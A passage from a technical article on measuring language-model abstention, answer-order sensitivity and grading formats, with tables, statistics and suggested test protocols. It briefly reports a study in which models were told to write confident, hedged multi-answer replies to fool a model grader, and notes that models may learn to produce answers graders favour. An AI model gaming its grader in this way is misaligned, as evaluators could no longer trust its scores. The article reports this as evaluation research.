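| One list, one answer | 61.8% | 27.7% |
| Average over ten rotations | 64.8% | 15.0% |
| Runoff | 64.6% | 0.0% |

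Averaging over rotations still leaves many flips because the starting order determines which rotations go into the average. The possible orders of ten options fall into 362,880 separate cycles of rotations, and a shuffle usually moves the question from one cycle to another. Averaging over every possible order would remove this dependence, but with ten options it would take over three million requests per question.

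Runoff is Huang and colleagues' method. It first shows the model each option alone and keeps the most likely few, usually three or four. It then compares these in every rotation of a ranking from the first step, so the original order is never used. Stopping after the first step would also remove the flips, but it lowered the two open models' average accuracy from 68% with an ordinary list to 63%, because a model shown one option at a time can't compare it with the others.

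Hanna and Feng found the same drawback when they had models score each option separately from 0 to 100. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on MMLU rose slightly, from 84.5% to 85.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 74.3% to 67.5%. On about a fifth of the questions, the two smallest models gave the correct option and another option the same top score, so the tie-breaking rule decided whether the answer was counted as correct. In a more extreme test, GPT-4.1 mini wrote an answer without seeing the options, and a program picked the option with the most similar text. The flip rate was zero by design, but accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary method.

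Retraining also produces a different system, and the reason it works isn't always obvious. Khan and L reduced Laya's flip rate from 25.8% to 7.2% by training it on 2,818 examples with shuffled options. Training on the same examples without shuffling reduced it to 11.4%, so most of the improvement came from training on the task rather than from shuffling.

The first row of the table above shows how a model behaves for someone who sends a question in only one order. A benchmark that published only the average over rotations would overstate GPT-6 Luna's accuracy for that person by 3 points and understate by nearly half the risk that a different order would have changed the answer.

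## Reading abstention and order effects together

Abstention and order sensitivity overlap because models tend to decline the questions they are least confident about, and Huang and colleagues found that reordering changes low-confidence answers most often. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* found lower confidence on flipped answers than on stable ones in 79 of 82 combinations of model and dataset.

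When a model can abstain, it does so on many of the questions where its answer would change with the order of the options. The flip rate among the questions it answers therefore falls, even if its choice between the remaining options depends on their order as much as before.

Second Guess, the method of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, deliberately uses this overlap. It withholds an answer if the model changes it when "I don't know" is added to the options. Across four small models, this cut wrong answers from 40.3% of questions to 20.1%, but also withheld correct answers to another 9.3%. Because the method turns changed answers into abstentions, a low flip rate among the answers it releases wouldn't mean that the underlying model had become more stable.

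### An example with 200 questions

Suppose a model gets 200 questions in two orders, with "I don't know" among the options each time.

| | Answered in the second order | Declined in the second order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in the first order | 134 (120 with the same answer, 14 with different answers) | 16 | 150 |
| Declined in the first order | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 154 | 46 | 200 |

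The model switches between answering and abstaining on 36 questions, or 18%, when the order changes. The abstention rate barely changes, from 25% in the first order to 23% in the second, because 20 of the switches are from abstaining to answering and 16 are the reverse. A tester who saw only the two rates could conclude only that between 2% and 48% of the questions had switched.

The flip rate depends on which questions and which changes the tester counts.

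| What counts as a flip | Calculation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| A different answer, among questions answered twice | 14/134 | 10.4% |
| A different answer, among all questions | 14/200 | 7.0% |
| Any changed reply, among all questions | (14 + 36)/200 | 25.0% |

Suppose the tester also asks the 200 questions without the abstention option, and the answer changes on 40 of them. These are the 14 that changed before and 26 of the 66 questions that the model had declined at least once. The flip rate is then 20% without abstention and 10.4% among the 134 questions answered twice with it. The same 14 of those 134 questions flip either way, so the rate is lower with abstention because the less stable questions dropped out. The difference doesn't show that offering abstention halved the model's order sensitivity.

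### Flips between answering and abstaining

*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* shows how much the mix of flips can vary between models. It used BBQ, a set of three-option questions about social groups in which one option is always a version of "unknown". In one item, the text describes a neighbourhood with a rich part and a poor part, and the question is which group uses drugs. The text doesn't include this information, so the correct option is "Can't answer".

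The researchers swapped the first two options and left the third in place. Laya almost never chose "unknown", and 88% of its flips were from one group to the other. In several other unstable models, 65% to 89% of the flips were between a group and "unknown". When Qwen3.5-4B chose "unknown" on an item without enough information, it switched to a group after the swap 27% of the time.

Jev, a commercial model, had a flip rate of no more than 2.1% in any category of question. It abstained on 99.5% of the items without enough information, so it had almost no answers to flip on those. About half of BBQ's items do give enough information, and Jev's flip rate on that half could be up to twice its overall rate. That would still be low, but the overall rate understates how often Jev flips on questions it has to answer.

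The overall abstention rate can stay nearly constant even when reordering the options makes a model switch between answering and abstaining on many questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues moved the correct answer in their MMLU questions and found only negligible changes in abstention. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 Turbo abstained on 11.2% of questions when the correct answer was in one of the three middle positions and on 12.8% when it was first or last. Given those totals, the model could have switched between answering and abstaining on anywhere from 1.6% to 24% of the questions.

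### Han's three rotations

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) contains the most detailed measurement of crossings. Han tested a version of Qwen3.8-27B after further training for a concise style and then for safety, using only the ambiguous questions from KoBBQ, a Korean counterpart of BBQ. These questions test social bias rather than factual knowledge, and the correct answer to every one is "unknown".

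Han gave the model 1,506 items in all three rotations, so "unknown" appeared once in each position. The analysis included the 1,402 items with a readable reply in every rotation.

| Position of "unknown" | Abstention rate | Difference from first position | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.58% | | |
| Second | 95.36% | +2.78 points | 0.87 to 5.15 |
| Third | 95.22% | +2.64 points | 0.56 to 5.30 |

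The model abstained least when "unknown" came first. On 7.8% of the items (about 109), it abstained in at least one rotation and answered in at least one other. Most of these changes cancelled out in the totals, and a single fixed rotation would have misstated the average abstention rate by only 0.21 points.

Even a small error can decide whether a model passes a test. Han had specified in advance that the model should abstain on at least 93% of the ambiguous items. In a second experiment, Han ran the full set of 8,139 items ten times, each time with a different random assignment of rotations to items. The abstention rate averaged 92.81% and ranged from 92.60% to 93.16%, falling below the 93% threshold in eight of the ten runs. All ten assignments were equally defensible, so a tester who ran only one could have reported either a pass or a fail.

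The choice of items mattered more than the rotation here. The abstention rate in the first experiment averaged 94.4% across the three rotations, which would have passed comfortably. That experiment used a different sample and left out items with an unreadable reply.

Some of the 7.8% may be random variation, because most of Han's measurements were single runs. When Han repeated one of them, the share of stereotyped answers changed by 0.013 percentage points, a net change of about one item in 8,139. That suggests little randomness, but more answers could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

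The effect may differ in size on factual questions. Han's model abstained on more than nine items in ten, correctly each time, so every crossing was a switch between a right reply and a wrong one. On a factual question whose correct option is on the list, a crossing may lose a correct answer or prevent an error. Moving "Unknown" had only a small average effect in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, but that doesn't rule out many crossings.

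### The problem with comparing only answered questions

Han warns against comparing two models, or two versions of a model, only on the questions that each one answered. The table shows how the replies to the 8,139 items changed with the safety training. A "counter-stereotyped" answer names the group that the stereotype doesn't target.

| Before safety training | Abstained after | Stereotyped after | Counter-stereotyped after | Unreadable after | Total |
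|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 6,421 | 11 | 0 | 87 | 6,519 |
| Stereotyped | 827 | 517 | 10 | 43 | 1,397 |
| Counter-stereotyped | 168 | 7 | 30 | 18 | 223 |
| Total | 7,416 | 535 | 40 | 148 | 8,139 |

After safety training, the number of stereotyped answers fell by more than half, from 1,397 to 535. Their share of all the model's answers rose, however, from 86% of 1,620 to 93% of 575. This happened because the model stopped answering most of the items, and nearly all its answers to the items it kept answering had already been stereotyped before training. Of the 535 stereotyped answers that remained, 517 had been stereotyped before. The percentages alone would therefore wrongly suggest that safety training had made the model more biased.

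Only 564 items got an answer from both versions. On those items, the share of stereotyped answers barely changed, from 93.4% before the training to 92.9% after it.

Selective accuracy has the same weakness. In the 200-question example, the model answers 150 questions in the first order and 154 in the second, but only 134 in both. If selective accuracy differs between the orders, the model may have given different answers, or it may have answered an easier set of questions in one order. Comparing accuracy on only the 134 shared questions keeps the set the same, but the result then applies only to questions the model answers in both orders, which are probably easier.

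A tester can avoid the problem by counting outcomes over all the questions, as in the table above, or by also requiring an answer to every question, so that each order covers the same 200 questions.

### From 100% abstention to none

The largest change in abstention comes from a study of medical images. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) asked MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, to grade photographs of retinas for diabetic eye disease. The prompt listed five grades and an abstention option. Hao and Floresca chose 256 photographs that the model graded correctly and confidently, then gradually degraded them until each was completely black.

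The model abstained on every black image when the abstention option was last in the list. When Hao and Floresca moved the option to the top by reversing the list, or to the middle by rotating it, the model graded every black image. The table also shows the abstention rates on images that were badly degraded but not black.

| Image | Abstention option last | Abstention option first | Abstention option in the middle |
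|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 32–37% | 0% | 13–15% |
| Blurred | 84% | 17% | 91% |
| Black | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The result for black images amounts to one question repeated 256 times, because the images and the prompt are identical. The blurred and noisy images are better evidence because they differ from one another. They also show that no single position always produces the most abstention, since the model declined blurred images most often when the abstention option was in the middle and noisy images most often when it was last.

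Reversing or rotating the list also moved the five grades, so the change may not come only from the position of the abstention option. The effect varied with the task. For photographs of skin lesions, the model never abstained on black images in any order. For yes-or-no questions about medical scans, it abstained on 11.7% of them with the abstention option last, 4.7% with it first and 1.6% with it in the middle.

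Hao and Floresca introduced another selection effect by keeping the photographs that the model graded correctly and confidently in the original order. In the reversed order, the model did so for only 85.5% of the same undamaged photographs, and the figure for the skin lesions was 39.6%. Selecting questions by a model's success in one order gives that order an advantage in every later comparison.

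### A joint protocol

Measuring both behaviours properly requires the same questions with and without an abstention option, in several orders and with repeated runs. For a set of four-option questions, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. Check the labels, and remove questions with options such as "all of the above".
2. Ask every question without an abstention option, in all four rotations.
3. Add "I don't know" as a fifth option and ask every question in all five rotations, so that this option also occupies each position once.
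4. Choose one order of each version and run it as many times as there are rotations, which means four identical runs without abstention and five with it.
5. On a smaller sample, keep the four answers in a fixed order and move only "I don't know".

One of the rotated runs can also serve as the first of the identical runs, so steps 2 to 4 take 4 + 5 + 3 + 4 = 16 requests per question, or 16,000 for 1,000 questions. Step 5 is included because a full rotation moves the answers and the abstention option together, so a change in abstention could come from moving either one.

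Wilcox and colleagues' Arctic questions already include an abstention option and list the options in random order, so asking each one in all five rotations would extend the same test to order sensitivity.

Rotations don't cover every order. Ok and colleagues compared the four rotations of four-option questions with other sets of four orders that also put each option in each position once. About one in ten of the model answers that were stable over the rotations changed on another such set. An answer that survives every rotation may therefore still change in another order, and testing a sample of questions in a few random orders can show how often that happens.

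### The transition table

A transition table shows how each question's outcome changes from one order to the other. This one also splits the 200 questions by whether each answer was right.

| First order | Correct in second | Wrong in second | Abstained in second | Unreadable in second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 104 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 116 |
| Wrong | 6 | 19 (3 with a different wrong answer) | 9 | 0 | 34 |
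| Abstained | 9 | 11 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Unreadable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 119 | 35 | 46 | 0 | 200 |

The usual summary figures hardly differ between the two orders. Accuracy over all questions is 58% and 59.5%, coverage is 75% and 77%, and selective accuracy is 77% in both. But a quarter of the replies changed between orders, and only the cells inside the table show where those changes occurred.

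With five rotations there are ten pairs of orders, too many to print a table for each. The tester can publish the average of the ten tables and sort the questions into four groups. In the example, the model always gives the same answer to 60% of the questions, always declines 15%, always answers 7% but gives different answers in different orders, and declines 18% in some orders but not others.

The runs without abstention show whether the model declines the right questions. Suppose that 12 of the 40 questions with unstable forced answers were among the 30 that the model declined in both orders. Abstention would then reliably protect a user from only those 12 unstable answers, because the model would still answer the other 28 questions in at least one order.

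### Unreadable replies

Dropping unreadable replies can bias both measures, because a reply may be unreadable for reasons related to uncertainty or to the order. Han's model gave 148 unreadable replies to the 8,139 items after its safety training and none before it. Han reread them and found that 42 had chosen one of the two groups. The scoring program had missed these partly because it couldn't recognise an option letter attached directly to Korean text. An earlier version of the program also counted replies such as "AB" as a choice of the first option.

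The share of unreadable replies can change even when only the random seed does. It was 1.8% after Han's original safety training, and 7.2% and 9.3% when Han repeated the training with two other seeds. Comparing these versions on readable replies alone would cover a different set of items for each one.

Testers should therefore save the full text of each reply, decide on the extraction rule before looking at the results, and give unreadable replies their own row and column in the transition table. They can also calculate how much those replies could change the crossing rate. Han's rotation experiment dropped 104 of 1,506 items. The crossing rate over all the items would be 7.3% instead of 7.8% if none of the dropped items crossed between answering and abstaining, and 14.2% if all of them did.

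### Paired tests

Because the same questions appear in every order, the tester should compare the orders question by question. The exact McNemar test checks whether the abstention rate differs between two orders. It uses only the questions that crossed, meaning the model abstained in one order and answered in the other. In the example, 20 crossed one way and 16 the other. If the two directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 62% of the time, so there is no evidence that the model abstains more in one order.

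That test can't show whether the order affects individual replies, because 18 crossings each way would look balanced even if the order caused all of them. To find that out, the tester has to compare the changes under reordering with the changes under repetition. Suppose 50 of the 200 replies change when the order changes and 10 change between two identical runs, with 6 questions in both groups. Then 44 questions change only under reordering and 4 only under repetition, a split that would almost never occur by chance.

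*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* compared how often decisions changed when a run was repeated with how often they changed under the swap. Repeating a run changed 0.52% of the BBQ decisions on average and 4.2% for the least repeatable model. That model's flip rate under the swap ranged from 38% to 73% across the categories, a gap too large for randomness to explain. The study also ran 44 tests comparing trained models with their untrained versions. Some of so many tests would look significant by chance, so it used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests.

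A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter, so Khan and L required differences to be both significant and at least 5 points. They set these conditions before calculating how well their remedy worked.

### Related questions and precision

Several replies to one question provide less evidence than the same number of replies to separate questions. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reports that Jev changed its answer in 20% of 120 comparisons on a set of questions called TREC, but those comparisons came from only 30 questions, each asked in four new orders. The margin of error would be about 7 points either way if all 120 comparisons were independent, and about 14 if the four comparisons for each question always agreed. Each new order is also compared with the same original reply, so when that reply is the unusual one, a single odd answer can count as four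 changes.

Separate questions can be related too, for example if they come from the same passage or fill in the same template. Han's 8,139 items came from only 264 templates. Han compared the original model with three versions trained for style with different random seeds. All three differed significantly from the original in abstention rate when the test treated every item as independent, but only one did when the test allowed for the shared templates.

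Han allowed for them with a cluster bootstrap. A program draws templates at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, and takes all the items from each. It calculates the result for the new set and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. For a flip rate, the tester would draw whole groups of related questions in the same way and keep all the rotations of a question together.

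If the questions are independent, the approximate 95% margin of error for a flip rate *f* on *n* questions is

1.96 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*)

For a 5% flip rate on 1,000 questions, this gives 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or about 1.4 points either way.

| Questions | Margin at a 5% flip rate | Margin at a 25% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 2.7 points |
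| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |

The formula is unreliable when there are few flips. With 2 flips in 200 questions, its interval extends below zero. The Wilson interval, which Khan and L used for proportions, avoids this.

Related questions widen the margin of error. With groups of *m* questions and a correlation of *r* between any two questions in the same group, it grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). For 1,000 questions in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is about 1.7, and the margin at a 5% flip rate grows from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. The set then provides about as much information as 360 independent questions.

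## What closed formats lose against open-ended answers

The multiple-choice version of the radiator question lists heat, light, solar and electrical as the possible answers. A person who asks a chatbot about radiators usually doesn't list possible answers. A closed format therefore changes the task as well as the scoring. The table compares closed formats with short answers of a few words and with long open-ended answers.

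| | Closed | Short answer | Long open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Right 1/k of the time | Rarely right | Rarely right, but the model chooses what to claim |
| Clues in the options | Common | None | None |
| Grading cost | A program compares letters | A model compares each reply with a reference | Someone has to extract claims, find sources and check them |
| Grading error | Close to zero if the label is right | Small with a good model grader, large with word matching | Larger, especially on whether a source supports a claim |
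| Clarity of abstention | The model picks an option | Depends on the prompt and the grader | Often partial |
| Control over order | Full | Nothing to reorder unless the prompt contains a list | Same as for short answers |
| Likeness to real use | Sorting, routing and choosing from a list | Looking up a fact | Advice, research and conversation |

### Guessing and partial knowledge

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much answer options help. They asked six chatbots with web search 150 questions about one day's BBC news stories, once with five options and once without. Gemini 3 Pro received only 100 of the questions, which left 850 pairs of replies. Accuracy was 86.9% with the options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three models graded the replies.

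Blind guessing explains only part of this gap. If the chatbots could answer 70.6% of the questions without options and guessed at random among five options on the rest, they would score about 76.5%. The other 10 points of the gap may arise because a chatbot can rule out some options, or because the options indicate which detail to search for. Some questions may also be too vague without their options.

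The answer options helped weaker models most. Without them, GPT-4o mini's score fell by 22 points, Grok 4's by 13 and Gemini 3 Pro's by 11. Multiple choice therefore understated the differences between the models, which fits the pattern Eltahir and colleagues found in their elimination credit.

### Clues in the options

A model can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models clearly beat a program that always picks the most common letter, by up to 33 percentage points. The largest gain came on HellaSwag, which asks how a short description of an everyday scene continues. People wrote its right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given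 the answers away.

The researchers tested three explanations. To check whether the models had memorised the answer letters, they kept the question but left the options blank or made all four identical. The models then did little or no better than the baseline. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they judged one option at a time than when they saw the whole list, which suggests that they had been comparing the options. Finally, the researchers asked the models to guess the missing question and answer it. They examined 43 ARC cases in which this led LLaMA-2 to the right option and the guessed question had an answer on the list, and the guess matched the meaning of the original question in 42% of them.

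In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. On items held out from training, it scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. MMLU-Pro's creators had used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, which lowered the score expected from guessing but apparently added clues. An attempt to repair HellaSwag also made it easier to answer from the options alone, with the trained model scoring 87% on the original and 93% on the corrected version.

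These scores show how much information the options contain, but a model that also sees the question may not use that information. Before this training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) later argued that beating chance without seeing the question doesn't always mean the test is flawed. They tested 12 newer models, and all still did so. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason first raised their options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers then read 180 of the models' written explanations. Some relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements or worked out what the question must have been. On ARC,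 the questions the models guessed matched the real ones 83% of the time when they picked the right option and 9% of the time when they picked a wrong one.

A written explanation may not show how a model reached its answer, but one experiment directly tested whether the model relied on shallow cues. The question was about exothermic reactions, which release heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine, but because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

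*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into an automatic check. Three leading models see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question. The program flags the question as having a shortcut if the models choose the right option but guess a different question. It flagged 21% of the questions on one of the 12 benchmarks tested. The best judge model agreed with human labels in 82% of cases, so the check makes some mistakes.

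Whether the model used a shallow cue or inferred the question matters less for abstention, because in both cases the options gave it information that a user would not have supplied and improved its chance of being right. A model that abstains when its confidence is low should abstain less often when it sees the options, so its abstention rate on multiple choice can't be assumed to hold without them.

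### Grading short answers

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching to grade answers written without options. The tested model is given only the question and writes an answer, which a second model then compares with the reference. This is easier than judging the answer unaided, because the second model doesn't have to work out the correct answer itself.

One test of answer matching used MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. It measured each matcher's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. The far larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the better matchers agreed with a human grader about as closely as a second human did.

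Agreement between multiple-choice and open-ended results on the same MATH problems was only 0.26, mainly because the model picked the right option on problems it couldn't solve without the list of options. This isn't a grading error in the usual sense, since the letter shows exactly which option the model picked. The low agreement counts against multiple choice only if the tester wants to know what the model can produce unaided.

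Answer matching was also cheaper than expected. Across 17 models, it cost no more than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer replies when they were given options. They often solved the problem first, failed to find their answer on the list, and then tried again or examined the options one by one. Restricting the model to a single letter would avoid the longer replies and make multiple choice much cheaper.

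Many multiple-choice questions make poor short-answer questions. For example, "Which of these metals is the densest?" can't be answered without the list of metals. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that had a single answer and that two people considered specific enough. This removed more than half of the questions and left a set with a larger share from science and mathematics than the original.

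The grader matters as much as the question. Moon labelled 300 short-answer replies without knowing which models had written them or how the automatic graders had marked them. A separate copy of Claude also labelled them and agreed with Moon on 97.3%, and Moon then settled the eight disagreements. On the 240 replies drawn at random, the main grader, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, matched the final labels on 97.1% (7 errors), while a rule-based grader that looks for set phrases matched them on 83.8% (39 errors).

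Moon chose the other 60 replies because the two graders disagreed about them. The model grader was right on 86.7% of these and the rule on 10.0%. In a later audit of 100 replies, half chosen at random and half from types that are hard to grade, the model grader matched the labels on 89% and the rule on 52%. A grader's accuracy therefore depends on which replies it grades, so testers should audit it on a sample of their own.

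A model could also write its answers to fool the grader. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026), researchers told two models to sound confident and to include several possible answers in one vague reply. Graders gave these replies lower marks than ordinary ones. But the replies did much better when graded on a continuous scale than when graded as simply right or wrong, so a yes-or-no verdict is the safer design.

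### When a reply counts as an abstention

With short answers, the grader has to judge whether a reply is an abstention. Moon's rule-based grader records an abstention if the first sentence contains a phrase such as "not sure" or "I don't know". Otherwise, it marks the reply correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, and wrong if not. These invented replies to the radiator question show where that goes wrong:

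- "I'm not sure, but I think it's heat." The rule records an abstention, although the model gave the right answer.
- "Something that warms the room, though I can't name it." The rule records an error, but the reply is partly right and partly an abstention.
- "Radiators differ. I can't say which energy this one gives off." The rule records an error, although the model gave no answer.
- "It gives off light, not heat." The rule marks this as correct because it contains the word "heat".
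- "I don't know. It is definitely heat." The rule records an abstention, but the reply contradicts itself and a human grader could defend either verdict.

Cases like the third were common in Moon's experiment. When the prompt stated a threshold of 0.75 but didn't prescribe any wording, the model grader counted about 20% of replies as abstentions. More than a third of those didn't declare the abstention in the first sentence. In three of the four model families, almost none declared it there, so the rule recorded hardly any abstentions for them. Some of the undeclared abstentions had reached the length limit before giving an answer, and other studies might count these as unreadable.

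The choice of grader changed one of Moon's findings. With the model grader, the models' decisions to answer showed a weak but detectable tendency to follow their stated confidence, but this tendency disappeared with the rule-based grader.

Telling models how to word an abstention solves most of the problem of identifying one. When Moon added the instruction "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", the two graders disagreed about abstention on only 0.4% of replies. But the instruction also made the models abstain far more often, so it changed the behaviour being tested.

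Hedged answers raise a further problem, because treating every hedge as an abstention would discard many right answers and leave most errors in place. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. These figures imply that, of every 1,000 answers, about 444 were wrong, and that the models hedged 110 of the wrong answers and 62 of the right ones. If a grader counted all 172 hedged answers as abstentions, coverage would fall by 17 points, selective accuracy would rise only from about 56% to 60%, and three quarters of the errors would remain.

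Some graders don't record abstentions. *LivingArena* (2026) instructs its grader to mark replies such as "I don't know" as wrong. A published error rate may therefore include abstentions, and readers have to check the grading prompt to find out.

Even when an abstention is easy to identify, a model may not abstain consistently. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, added a "none of the above" option to MMLU questions and compared which ones a model declined before and after shuffling the options. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made the same choice to answer or decline on 91% to 93% of questions. But they declined few questions, and of those they declined at least once, they declined only 16% to 25% both times. Inserting stray spaces into the prompt had almost the same effect, so the instability wasn't specific to option order.

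### What long answers reveal

Short questions test one fact at a time. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models on long answers in continuing conversations. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the first two replies, another model writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three replies. The prompts include an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

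Checking the replies takes several steps:

1. A model extracts individual claims from the reply, each with its cited source.
2. It searches the web for evidence in up to five rounds and can open full documents, including PDFs.
3. A program selects the most relevant passages.
4. A judge model decides whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

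The second part of step 4 catches errors that a short-answer test would miss. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but said that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper actually requires answers that don't change over time.

Such errors were much more common than invented sources. Claude Opus 4.5 without web search had a faulty reference in 38.6% of claims on the research questions, and the source failed to support the claim in 83.9%. These figures fell to 7.0% and 29.5% with web search. For GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, web search reduced the share of claims that the source failed to support by less, from 73.8% to 51.6%. Newer models have replaced both, but the results show why a working citation is weak evidence that a claim is true.

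Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first reply reappeared in later replies. Hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on in the three subjects that required citations, but fell in programming, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower.

This kind of checking is slower and less exact than comparing answer letters. To test the judge, two postgraduates extracted and checked just over 120 claims from ten replies, which took about ten hours. The judge matched their decisions 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two postgraduates agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time, respectively. All ten replies were about research papers, so the judge's accuracy on law and medicine is less certain.

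Fan and colleagues' main score also leaves out abstention. It is the share of checkable claims that fail, so it resembles selective risk reported without coverage. A model that made one correct claim and declined the rest of the question would score perfectly. Fan and colleagues checked at most five claims per reply to limit the effect of length, but the number of claims still varied. On the legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had similar hallucination rates at low and high reasoning effort (46.2% and 44.8%). At high effort, however, it had 1,454 claims checked, compared with 1,184 at low effort, which works out to about 100 more false claims.

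The follow-up questions also make models harder to compare. Each one depends on the tested model's previous answer, so two models get the same question only in the first turn.

To study abstention directly, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about obscure or invented facts. The models abstained much more often on these than in the long answers. On questions about artworks and research papers, they declined more often when the item was invented and tended to give false answers when it was real but obscure. The short and long questions had different content, so the difference in abstention can't be attributed to length alone. Still, it shows that a model's abstention rate on short questions is a poor predictor of how often it will abstain in a long answer.

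### Where order effects return

An open-ended question has no options to permute, so the flip rate and the position gap don't apply, and the tester can't measure order sensitivity. The lack of options also removes one source of variation in the result, but other trivial changes to the prompt can still alter a reply, as Zhao and colleagues' test with stray spaces shows.

Order matters again whenever the prompt contains a list. A chatbot with web search receives a list of sources, and the first may influence its answer more. Suzgun and colleagues describe a Hindi question about what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article put the figure at 7%, while English sources put it at 10% to 12%. The models answered from the English sources, which the researchers attribute to the search system ranking them higher. They didn't reorder the sources, so the example doesn't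 show whether the models would have answered differently if the Hindi article had come first.

A tester can check whether document order affects the answers by saving the retrieved documents and presenting them in several orders, with repeated runs of one order for comparison. The same design works for systems that generate several candidate answers and then use a model to choose the best.

The order of options can also affect scoring. Moon asked each model whether its own short answer was correct, with "True" and "False" as options A and B. Moon asked in both orders and averaged the probabilities to keep a preference for one letter from distorting the result.

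### The case for each format

Chandak and colleagues argue that evaluations should test the text models write themselves, because that is mostly what people use. They also found that the choice of format changes which model looks best. On questions suitable for both formats, several models optimised for chat, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, ranked higher on free answers than on multiple choice, while some open models fell sharply. Someone choosing a chatbot from the multiple-choice ranking could therefore have picked the wrong one.

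Suzgun and colleagues, by contrast, found that their six models ranked in the same order with and without options, whichever model did the grading. The two results are compatible, because a change of format is more likely to reverse a narrow lead than a wide one. Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models, many with similar scores, while the six models in the other study ranged in accuracy from 69% to 96% over the full study.

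Closed formats give the tester more control, because the right answer can be deleted or moved and no grader has to interpret the reply. Chandak and colleagues themselves suggest reporting multiple-choice results alongside matched answers, since a model that does well only when another model grades it may have learned to produce answers the grader favors. Some real tasks are also closed. For example, a program that routes customers' messages to one of 20 departments has to pick from that list and couldn't use a free-form answer.

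Neither side has shown which format measures abstention more accurately. An "I don't know" option may prompt a model to decline when it otherwise wouldn't, while a short-answer prompt that never mentions abstention may make the model seem less cautious than it could be.

### Asking the same questions both ways

A tester who can afford both formats can use each to check the other:

1. Choose questions that make sense without their options and have one answer. Write a reference answer for each, with accepted variants.
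2. Put every question to every model in both formats. Use the same wording to permit abstention, and state the same threshold if the prompt gives one.
3. Rotate the options in the closed version, and run the short-answer version the same number of times.
4. Audit the short-answer grader on a few hundred replies, including hedged and partial ones.
5. Rank the models in each format by coverage, by selective accuracy and by the score at a chosen threshold.

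The threshold in step 2 needs to be well above the accuracy a model would get by guessing on the closed version. Otherwise, the model will have a reason to decline only in the short-answer version.

The tester can then report which pairs of models keep their order in both formats. Six models form 15 pairs. If 12 pairs keep their order and the models in the other three differ by less than the margin of error, the format hardly affects the ranking. If one model clearly leads another in one format and clearly trails it in the other, the report should give both rankings instead of averaging them. A table of individual questions is also useful, because a model can have the same abstention rate in both formats while declining different questions.

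Suzgun and colleagues' study comes closest to this design, but it compares accuracy, not abstention. The nearest comparison for abstention combines two separate studies of GPT-4o. The model declined 1.0% of SimpleQA's short-answer questions but 56.6% of the four-option versions in the Google DeepMind study, even though it was more likely to be right when given options. Differences between the two studies' prompts probably explain much of this gap, so a paired test needs to keep the wording the same.

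One format is enough for many purposes. Measuring order sensitivity requires a list of answer options, as does testing whether a model notices that the correct one is missing. To measure how often a chatbot invents dates or names, a tester should use short answers and a grader that records abstentions separately. For a legal or medical assistant that writes whole pages, only long answers show whether its cited sources support its claims. The tester then has to set aside resources for checking those claims, and should also count the questions the assistant leaves unanswered.
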